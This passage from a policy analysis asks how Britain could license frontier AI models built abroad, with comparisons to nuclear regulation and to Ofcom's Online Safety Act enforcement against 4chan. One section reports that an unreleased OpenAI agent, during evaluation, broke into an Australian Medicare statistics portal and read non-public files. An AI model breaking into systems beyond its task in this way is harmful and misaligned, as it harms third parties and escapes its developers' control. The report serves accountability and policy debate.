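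The US company sees the Toronto firm's requests arriving from Canadian servers and may be unable to tell that 40 of the users are in Britain. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines deal with a similar problem. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from where others may distribute or use its model, a firm that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider instead. Britain could copy this rule, but the Toronto firm couldn't write a safety case for a model it reached only through an API. In practice it would have to use a licensed model or stop selling in Britain.

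The New York bank's customers receive text the model wrote but don't use the model. For AI systems, as distinct from the models inside them, the EU Act also applies to some foreign companies when only the output is used in the EU. A British licence that went this far would make any foreign company that uses AI to draft letters to people in Britain a possible offender. Parliament could instead require a licence only when people in Britain use the model itself. The bank would then need one if it put the model on its website to answer British customers' questions.

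The regulator could act on the training run and the internal use only through clause 5, which would usually come too late to prevent either. If the company decided not to sell in Britain, people in Leeds would be safe from what the service might tell them, but an agent running on the model in California could still reach British computers over the internet.

### The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

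In June 2026, an OpenAI agent caused harm in Australia without being supplied to anyone there. While researching public medical spending, it broke into a government portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read files that weren't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which relies on documents that a minister gave to parliament, dates the break-in to 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

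OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September and said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

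An Australian Senate inquiry into AI and data centres asked the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to attend a hearing on 1 October. Neither agreed, and both companies blamed the late invitation (Stan, 2026, *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI*). A Russian-language report, *Альтман и Амодей пропустят слушания в Сенате Австралии по ИИ* (2026), says that the committee couldn't compel executives who were outside Australia. Even with the legal power to do so, it would have struggled to enforce a summons in San Francisco.

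OpenAI did send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a separate parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October, where he apologised. The company has a team and customers in Australia, which probably made it more willing to cooperate.

The agent had no Australian users. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) describes an unreleased model, and OpenAI said the breaches happened while it was evaluating the model. Australians could use ChatGPT at the time, but nothing suggests that it played any part in the breaches. A licence for supply to Australian users would therefore not have affected whether OpenAI could run the agent.

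A supply licence might have changed what happened next if its conditions had required OpenAI to report such incidents quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

Australia plans to regulate what frontier AI companies do before release if they do business in the country. On 10 November the government announced mandatory protections for all frontier AI companies that wish to operate there. They would have to maintain security controls at every stage of development, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The firm notes that the government hasn't published a draft law or set the thresholds for deciding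 who is covered. Ministers plan to introduce legislation in 2027. They have announced duties but haven't mentioned requiring approval before a company starts.

The parliamentary committee that heard Kwon wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. For companies that train abroad, it suggests using the international network of AI safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Australia could then learn about a training run in Texas without sending its own inspectors, much as ONR uses American assessments of reactor designs. This would depend on companies giving the institutes access and on the institutes sharing their findings.

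The government's review of the incident also suggested a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Such an offence could be based on effects in Australia, so the Australian Parliament could apply it to a company with no customers there. The police would still need to learn of the incident and trace it to the company. They had not opened an investigation into OpenAI, saying that nobody had formally reported a crime.

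Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. A developer that sold nothing in Australia would not have held a supply licence requiring it to send such an email.

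## What could Britain do if a foreign developer ignored the licence?

If Estuary Power started its reactor without a licence, ONR could have inspectors on site the same day. The Energy Act 2013 lets them enter the site, examine the plant, demand documents and question staff. They can also serve a prohibition notice, which can stop dangerous work immediately. The offshore regulator can also ban a platform from operating. The company can't secretly move its reactor abroad, and a court can convict its directors individually. Fines are usually easy to collect too. In October 2024, a court fined Sellafield Ltd, which runs Britain's largest nuclear site, £332,500 after ONR prosecuted it for cyber security failings.

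Suppose the US company opens its service to users in Leeds without a supply licence. British inspectors have no right to enter its data centre in Ireland or its offices in California, so an AI regulator would need a substitute for each of these powers.

| Power over an installation | Nearest substitute for a model held abroad | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Enter and inspect | A legal demand for information | A company with nothing in Britain can ignore it |
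| Prohibit operation | Cutting off British users, payments or resellers | The model keeps running elsewhere |
| Notice if the plant moves | A duty to report where the weights are | Nobody can see an unreported copy |
| Prosecute directors | Prosecuting them if they come to Britain | Most of them live abroad |
| Fine the operator | A fine collected from British assets | Foreign courts may refuse to help |

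Extradition probably wouldn't help. The treaty between Britain and the United States covers only conduct that both countries punish with at least a year in prison, and running a model without a British licence isn't a crime in California. The threat of prosecution would be most serious for Google DeepMind, the developer with the strongest British ties, because its leaders work in London.

### How the Online Safety Act reaches foreign websites

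The *Online Safety Act 2023* is Britain's main attempt to regulate foreign companies that reach the public over the internet. It requires social media companies, search engines and pornography sites, among others, to protect people in the UK from illegal content and children from other harmful material. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it.

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers social media and search services that have "links with the United Kingdom". Under section 4, a service has these links if it has a significant number of UK users or targets them. It also has them if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content poses a material risk of significant harm to people there. An AI Act could borrow this last test to cover a small foreign developer with a dangerous model and few British users. The test would still not cover a model that only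 the developer's own staff could use.

Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Latham & Watkins' *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. It can also order changes to a service, but section 133 of the Act limits those changes to how the service operates in the UK or affects UK users.

If a breach continues, Ofcom can ask a court for "business disruption measures". The court can order payment companies or advertisers to stop dealing with the service, or order internet providers to block it. Under section 146, Ofcom can seek a block only if an order against payment companies or advertisers has failed to prevent significant harm or would probably fail to.

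Because the Online Safety Act doesn't require a licence, Ofcom usually has to investigate how well a service protects its users before it can punish the provider. Under a licensing system, an AI regulator would only have to show that a company was supplying a frontier model without permission. Needing less evidence would help most in an emergency. Ofcom's online safety director told a Lords committee in October that getting an interim court order takes almost as much evidence as getting a full one (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*).

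Some AI services may face these sanctions soon. Ministers already have the power to extend the Act to AI-generated illegal content through secondary legislation, according to the lawyer Graham Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*

### 4chan's refusal to pay

4chan is an American message board whose content includes pornography and conspiracy theories. In August 2025, Ofcom provisionally found that its owner had failed to answer a legal demand for information. Ofcom fined the company £20,000 in October, the first fine under the Act, and then imposed daily penalties totalling the maximum of £6,000. In March 2026 it fined the company another £520,000, of which £450,000 was for not checking users' ages, according to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026).

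The company refused to pay, citing the US Constitution's protection of free speech. Its lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied to Ofcom with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, LBC reported. When Ofcom renewed its demand in July, he sent another, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had also sued Ofcom in Washington, DC, in August 2025. The court dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 for lack of jurisdiction. According to The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan's case against Britain's media regulator*, the judge said the forums were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

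The dismissal didn't help Ofcom collect the money. The judge noted that the forums had no presence abroad, so Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States. He added, in passages quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and don't necessarily have to enforce foreign penal judgments. These remarks weren't part of the decision, but the point about penal judgments should still worry an AI regulator, because a fine for operating without a licence might count as penal even if it had nothing to do with free speech.

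Dame Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told MPs on 20 October that Ofcom would not recover every fine if foreign courts obstructed it. Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, called this an admission of defeat. He thought Ofcom might still seek to block the site in Britain, and said 4chan had already accepted that risk.

### The other companies Ofcom fined

By early October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines totalling more than £7 million on 11 providers, according to Griffiths. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount imposed.

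The fines look more effective if the aim is to change what companies do. Dawes said on 29 October that nine of the 11 companies had either introduced the protections Ofcom wanted or left the UK, according to LBC's *Ofcom 'chasing down' unpaid social media fines*. For example, a pornography provider had introduced age checks by the time Ofcom announced a £730,000 fine against it in September. Four others, which Ofcom fined a total of £875,000 at the end of November, had all blocked British visitors, according to Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures*.

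The provider of an American suicide forum also withdrew from Britain, but only after a long dispute. Ofcom began investigating in 2025 and fined the provider £950,000 in May 2026 because its attempts to block British visitors hadn't worked properly. The provider then fixed the block, and in July Ofcom said it had no legal options left. Neither Ofcom nor a British court could shut the site down worldwide, and Ofcom couldn't get a court order just because the fine was unpaid or the forum might come back. People in Britain could still reach the forum through a virtual private network (VPN).

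Ofcom has asked for stronger powers, including court orders that take effect before a site returns and the power to demand urgent action on its own authority. An AI regulator would need similar powers from the start, because a model might be obsolete by the end of an investigation as long as the one into the suicide forum.

The fined companies are also unlike a frontier AI developer. Griffiths says Ofcom's early cases mostly involved small foreign services, which are harder to make pay, and he expects larger firms to be more likely to pay. Meta, TikTok and X gave this view some support by going to the High Court in London to challenge Ofcom's demands for data about harmful content. They lost on 30 October, as The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026) reported.

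According to Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026), the court held that Ofcom decides what information it needs, and that judges will ask only whether its decision was rational. The companies complained about the cost but hadn't shown how much of it the demands caused. An AI regulator with a similar power could demand a developer's test results without first proving that the model was dangerous.

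### What would work against a large AI developer

A US AI company would have more to lose in Britain than 4chan does. Suppose it earns £20 billion a year worldwide, including £1 billion from British customers. A fine of 10% of its worldwide revenue would be £2 billion, or two years of British sales. If the safety case cost £50 million, applying for a licence would be much cheaper than paying the fine or giving up the British market.

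The regulator could collect the fine through British courts if the company had assets in Britain. These wouldn't automatically include its London subsidiary's bank account, because the subsidiary is a separate company. But the parent's shares in the subsidiary are British property, and a court can order customers who owe the parent money to pay the regulator instead. Parliament could also make the subsidiary liable for the fine, as the Online Safety Act does in some circumstances.

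Britain would probably find it easier to act against resellers than against the developer. Many British businesses buy access to models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, all of which have customers, staff and buildings in Britain. Clause 7 of the draft Act would bar them from offering people there a product built on an unlicensed model. Amazon would be unlikely to risk its British cloud business to keep one supplier's model on sale. This would work less well against Google, which develops its own models and sells them through its own cloud.

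The government could also stop buying from the developer. The Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers bar suppliers from public contracts on certain grounds, and Parliament could make supplying an unlicensed model one of those grounds. Banning essential private companies from buying from the developer would hurt it more. In October 2022, the government ordered 35 telecoms companies to remove equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Huawei didn't have to cooperate, because the duty fell on its British customers. A similar order could stop banks, hospitals and energy companies from using an unlicensed model.

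Blocking access would be a cruder measure. An internet provider can block a chatbot's website fairly easily, but businesses usually reach the model from their own software, often through a cloud service. Blocking the cloud service's addresses could cut off thousands of unrelated customers. Stopping payments would be more precise, but it wouldn't affect a free chatbot.

Blocking would be most useful against a developer with no British office, such as DeepSeek. But it would not stop British firms that run DeepSeek's open-weight models themselves, so the regulator would have to deal with those firms one by one.

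### Training runs and published weights

None of these measures would directly stop the training run in Texas. If an Act allowed it, a British court could order the company to halt the run, and could seize its British property if it disobeyed. A company with a large British business might comply, but one that didn't sell in Britain could ignore the order, and an American court would be unlikely to enforce it.

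Nor could the regulator recall published weights. A prohibition notice can make a reactor safe because there is only one of it.

### What critics say enforcement would cost

If a developer left, British users would lose its service, including many who might have done nothing risky with it. At the end of March 2023, for example, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after making changes the authority had asked for, including clearer privacy information and an age check.

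In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries to measure the effect of Italy's ban on ChatGPT. They found that Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose sharply, which probably explains much of the recovery.

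Critics are right that users would evade a block. Supporters can reply that it could still put pressure on a developer. A hospital or bank won't rely on a VPN to reach an illegal supplier, so the developer would still lose its most valuable customers. But a criminal who wanted help with a cyberattack would use a VPN, or could attack Britain from another country. A block would therefore be more useful for putting pressure on the developer than for keeping users out.

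The American government might retaliate. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has warned companies against complying with foreign censorship rules and named the Online Safety Act, according to Burges Salmon's *4chan challenges Ofcom's jurisdiction under the UK's Online Safety Act*. Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove the legal immunity of foreign regulators accused of censoring Americans, letting their targets sue them in American courts, according to Byrne, who supports the bills and is quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*. The American government might also apply pressure through trade. In December 2025, it paused a technology agreement with Britain, reportedly because of Britain's food standards and digital services tax.

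Ofcom argues that foreign companies already have to follow British law when they sell in Britain. Its enforcement director, Suzanne Cater, compared online services to toys, which no company may sell to British children if they are unsafe. This argument would suit a supply licence, which would not affect American users. A licence concerned with cyberattacks or biological weapons should also draw fewer complaints about censorship than rules on what people post, though it could still draw some because a regulator might require a model to refuse some questions. Even a well-drafted licence could lead to a trade dispute, and ministers would have to decide how much they were willing to lose.

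### Help from the regulator at home

Financial regulators have partly solved the problem that defeated the SFO in the KBR case. Under a memorandum agreed in 2002 through the International Organization of Securities Commissions, more than 120 regulators help each other gather evidence. They include Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

If the FCA suspects that someone in New York used inside information to trade shares in a British company, it can ask the SEC for the trader's bank and trading records, and for a statement from the trader. The SEC can use its own legal powers to get them, even if the trader broke no American law. The memorandum isn't legally binding, and a regulator can refuse a request on grounds such as its country's national interest.

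A similar agreement for AI could give a British regulator the training records from Texas and reports of internal use in California. It couldn't get either by blocking a website. The regulator would need an American counterpart with the power to demand these documents and permission to share them. California already collects some of this information, but its law doesn't mention sharing even incident reports with foreign governments.

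Cooperation would also be more useful for gathering evidence than for stopping a developer. The SEC can help the FCA to build a case, but the memorandum doesn't require it to collect the FCA's fines. An American AI regulator could halt a training run only if American law gave it that power, and the lack of a British licence would probably not be grounds for using it.

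## Does the poor fit explain why Britain has no frontier AI licence?

The poor fit is part of the reason. The minister for AI has told MPs that the location of the big developers limits what Britain can do. But ministers knew where the developers were when they promised a frontier AI law in 2024, and they put it off for other reasons. Location better explains why Britain couldn't extend its nuclear or offshore regime to AI, and why ministers prefer international agreement to requiring British permission.

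### Promises and delays since 2023

In its white paper of March 2023, the Conservative government proposed no new AI law at first. It set out five principles, including safety and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their sectors. That November Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Leading developers agreed there that governments should help test new models before release, and Sunak set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) to do the testing.

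Labour's 2024 manifesto went further, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech in July 2024 repeated the aim without naming a bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration, and in June that they would delay it by at least another year so that it could also cover matters such as copyright.

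By January 2026 the government would no longer discuss a timetable. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said when asked about the bill that ministers don't speculate about future sessions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For the 2026–27 session, the government brought forward a Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill but no frontier AI bill.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. His government's AI update to the Commons on 7 September contained no frontier AI bill either. A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. In October Narayan announced plans for handling incidents caused by AI agents, and said the government was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, said the announcement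 contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The government tabled its amendment to the Bill a week later.

### What other proposals would regulate

Backbench MPs and peers have filled some of the gap with proposals of their own, and they disagree about the object.

| Proposal | What it would regulate | What it would do |
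|---|---|---|
| Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, 2023 and 2025 | Businesses that develop, supply or use AI | Create an AI authority and require a responsible officer |
| Alex Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Bill, June 2026 | Data centres and the AI used in them | Give ministers last-resort powers in an emergency |
| Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, September 2026 | Development of superintelligent AI | Ban it |
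| Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones's amendment to the Cyber Bill | AI products and services | Treat them as digital services under the Bill |
| Damian Hinds's bill on automated software, June 2026 | Bots that visit UK websites | Make them declare their operator and purpose |

None of these amendments would create a licence. Sobel's, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, hosted by the campaign group ControlAI, comes nearest to the installation model, because its emergency powers depend on an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. Those powers would probably not apply to a model running in Ireland. Kidron and Clement-Jones were mainly asking whether the Bill's definition of a digital service already includes generative AI models. Their explanatory note, published by UK Parliament, says the amendment "probes" this.

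Sobel's ban would attach to development. He meant it as a first step towards international rules (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The government refused to support it but left open narrower measures on national security. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, also wants Britain to restrict superintelligent AI and seek an agreement with other countries (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). Hinds's bill has the most practical connection with Britain, since the websites are here. Courts could order British internet providers to block persistent offenders (Press Gazette, *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*).

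The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee comes closer to a licence than any of them. The gaps it lists include the lack of safety evidence before release and the lack of any power to halt deployment. A law that filled both gaps would give a regulator most of what ONR has at a hold point. The committee also wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm, and it thinks no single approach will be enough.

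### What ministers have said about location

Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked Narayan in July 2026 whether it was satisfactory that AISI couldn't force companies to hand over models before release. Narayan replied that none of the companies was in Britain "from an incorporation or training point of view", and accepted that their absence "does limit the policy space". He said Britain has "no statutory ambit" over open models from China (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026).

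Maynard suggested to Narayan that Britain couldn't stop a model from being released. Narayan agreed, and doubted that stopping models was practical when capable ones were also coming out of China. He wanted Britain to make its computer systems and public services harder to attack, because it couldn't rely on containing the models.

Narayan overstated this territorial reason for caution about legislating. He had told peers and MPs in February that many of the staff behind Google's Gemini models worked at Google DeepMind in London. Parliament could also regulate a Chinese developer that offered its model to British users, even if the fines proved hard to collect.

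At the February hearing, recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti pointed out that Britain requires prior approval for medicines but not for AI. Narayan answered that AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet". He argued that it has too many uses for one approval regime, so regulators should mostly deal with particular harms after release. He didn't blame the lack of a site or building to license, and his objection would apply equally to a model trained in Britain.

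By October he was using location as an argument for more control. He said in a speech that much of the technology Britain depends on comes from abroad, that the state needs meaningful control over it, and that the government would legislate where necessary.

### Testing by agreement

Narayan's main argument against a new law has been that voluntary testing works. AISI, which does the testing, has more than 100 technical specialists. In July he said that Britain was the only country outside the United States able to test closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and that he knew of no country outside the United States that had got such access by law. He asked why Britain should replace a method that was working, though he didn't rule out giving it a legal basis later. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the Lords in June that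 AISI was one of a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release.

Even when AISI has access to a model, it may not be able to test it thoroughly. Maynard said AISI had been unable to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that lack of time had limited it to interim results on two Anthropic models. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models. The committee concluded in November that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

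Testers can also lose access to models. The Trump administration once blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing the leading models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Ministers talked to the developers and the American government for several weeks, partly at a gathering the King hosted at Dumfries House. Narayan then told the Commons that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

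A British law might not have prevented this. If the US government told an American company to withhold a model and the British government told it to hand the model over, the company would almost certainly obey the US government. It could then comply with British law only by staying out of the British market. The preference for voluntary testing is therefore a real explanation for the lack of a licence, but it partly depends on where the companies are based, since ministers rely on goodwill because they have so little power over them.

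### Growth and the American alliance

Ministers have moved away from new rules on AI because of their growth policy. When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the minister first mentioned a bill to make regulation support growth, according to Hansard. Blair McDougall, then a business minister, told MPs that he expected AI to feature heavily in the bill's "sandboxes", which relax some rules so that companies can test new products.

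A licence could delay access to new models. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulatory friction, although a developer might also hold back a product for commercial reasons. Labour promised both growth and binding AI rules in the same manifesto, so growth alone can't explain why it kept one promise and postponed the other.

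The wish to stay close to Washington fits the timing of the 2025 delay better. In February that year, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, and two weeks later the Guardian reported on the delayed bill. At the February 2026 hearing, Lord Rook, a Labour peer, raised rumours that pursuing a technology deal with the Americans was weakening Britain's ties with other countries. Narayan replied that he had recently met ministers from several of them.

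This explanation has weakened since Burnham took office. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told the July hearing that the Financial Times had reported concern among Burnham's team about relying on an American model of AI. Yet the new government hadn't introduced a frontier AI bill by early December. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he became prime minister. The new government's other priorities may be enough to explain why it introduced no bill in those months.

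### Uncertain science and no Piper Alpha

Before the Bletchley summit, Sunak asked how governments could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. His government said in February 2024 that every country would eventually need AI legislation, once it understood the risks better. The science is still unsettled. In a letter to Burnham on 29 November 2026, AISI said it was highly uncertain whether AI could come to build more capable AI without any human involvement.

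Ministers have also struggled to say what a law should cover. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government couldn't agree how far rules should go or which risks they should address. According to Miller, when Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of an incident the new clause in the Cyber Bill would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

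Uncertainty about how to measure a model's safety is a good reason to hesitate over a licence, because the regulator would have to decide in advance that the model was safe enough. But it is a poor reason not to require developers to report serious incidents, because a company can report that its agent broke into someone's computers before anyone has settled how to measure safety. Britain has neither a licence nor a reporting duty, so immature testing can't be the whole explanation.

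Parliament introduced reactor licensing before mature methods existed. It passed the first nuclear licensing Act in 1959, three years after Britain's first large nuclear power station opened. But the Act also followed a 1957 reactor fire at Windscale in Cumberland that spread radioactive material across the countryside. Offshore law followed disasters too. The drilling rig Sea Gem collapsed in 1965, killing 13 people, and Parliament passed a law on the safety of offshore installations in 1971. Safety cases became a requirement offshore after the Piper Alpha disaster.

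AI has had no such disaster, and its smaller incidents have led to smaller measures. Miller says the Hugging Face attack is widely seen as the reason the Lords added AI agents to the Cyber Bill. In late November, attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that they had used AI. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that the department took some services offline but kept paying benefits, and had found no evidence of stolen personal data. Days later Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. If the attack had stopped millions of people's benefits for a month, it might have led to a bill.

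### What location does explain

Foreign developers' location can't by itself explain why Britain has no frontier AI law. The EU and three American states have passed such laws without having a facility to license. Britain enforces the Online Safety Act against foreign websites, and requires foreign companies to get permission before they sell medicines or run gambling sites here. Ministers are also legislating on AI itself. Narayan told the February hearing that the government was clarifying developers' criminal liability for models that can create child sexual abuse material. It was also seeking powers to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act.

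The poor fit helps to explain why ministers extended the existing regimes to carbon storage but not to frontier AI. The nuclear list is limited to atomic energy. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is more promising, because it also protects the public from risks created by people's work, and section 84 doesn't specify how far from Great Britain an Order in Council can apply it. But an order applying the Act to a data centre in Texas would lack the international backing that the offshore Order has, and one limited to British data centres wouldn't cover most frontier training.

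A frontier AI licence therefore needs a new Act, which has to compete for parliamentary time and can't pass quietly as an amendment to a list. This gives the concerns behind the rival explanations more effect, because a government worried about growth, Washington or the state of the science can delay a bill by leaving it out of the next session.

Because the developers are foreign, refusing prior approval also does more harm to Britain than enforcing other kinds of rule. If a foreign developer breaks a reporting duty, a regulator can fine it while British customers keep using its model. If the regulator refuses a licence, those customers lose the model, while the developer keeps its sales everywhere else. Ministers could accept that when they licensed gambling, because no essential service depends on online casinos. According to Smith, Britain has no general-purpose model of its own to fall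 back on. Its dependence on foreign suppliers may therefore be a bigger obstacle to a licence than the limits of its law.

An international agreement would avoid some of this difficulty, because the developer's own government could enforce it. Burnham told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that he wanted one, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Liam Byrne, 2026). He set out four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves good purposes. Independent experts might do the checks from inside the companies. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 group of large economies, whose presidency Britain takes over in 2027.

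In the announcement *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with testing. It promises to pass the Cyber Bill but doesn't mention a frontier AI bill or a licence.
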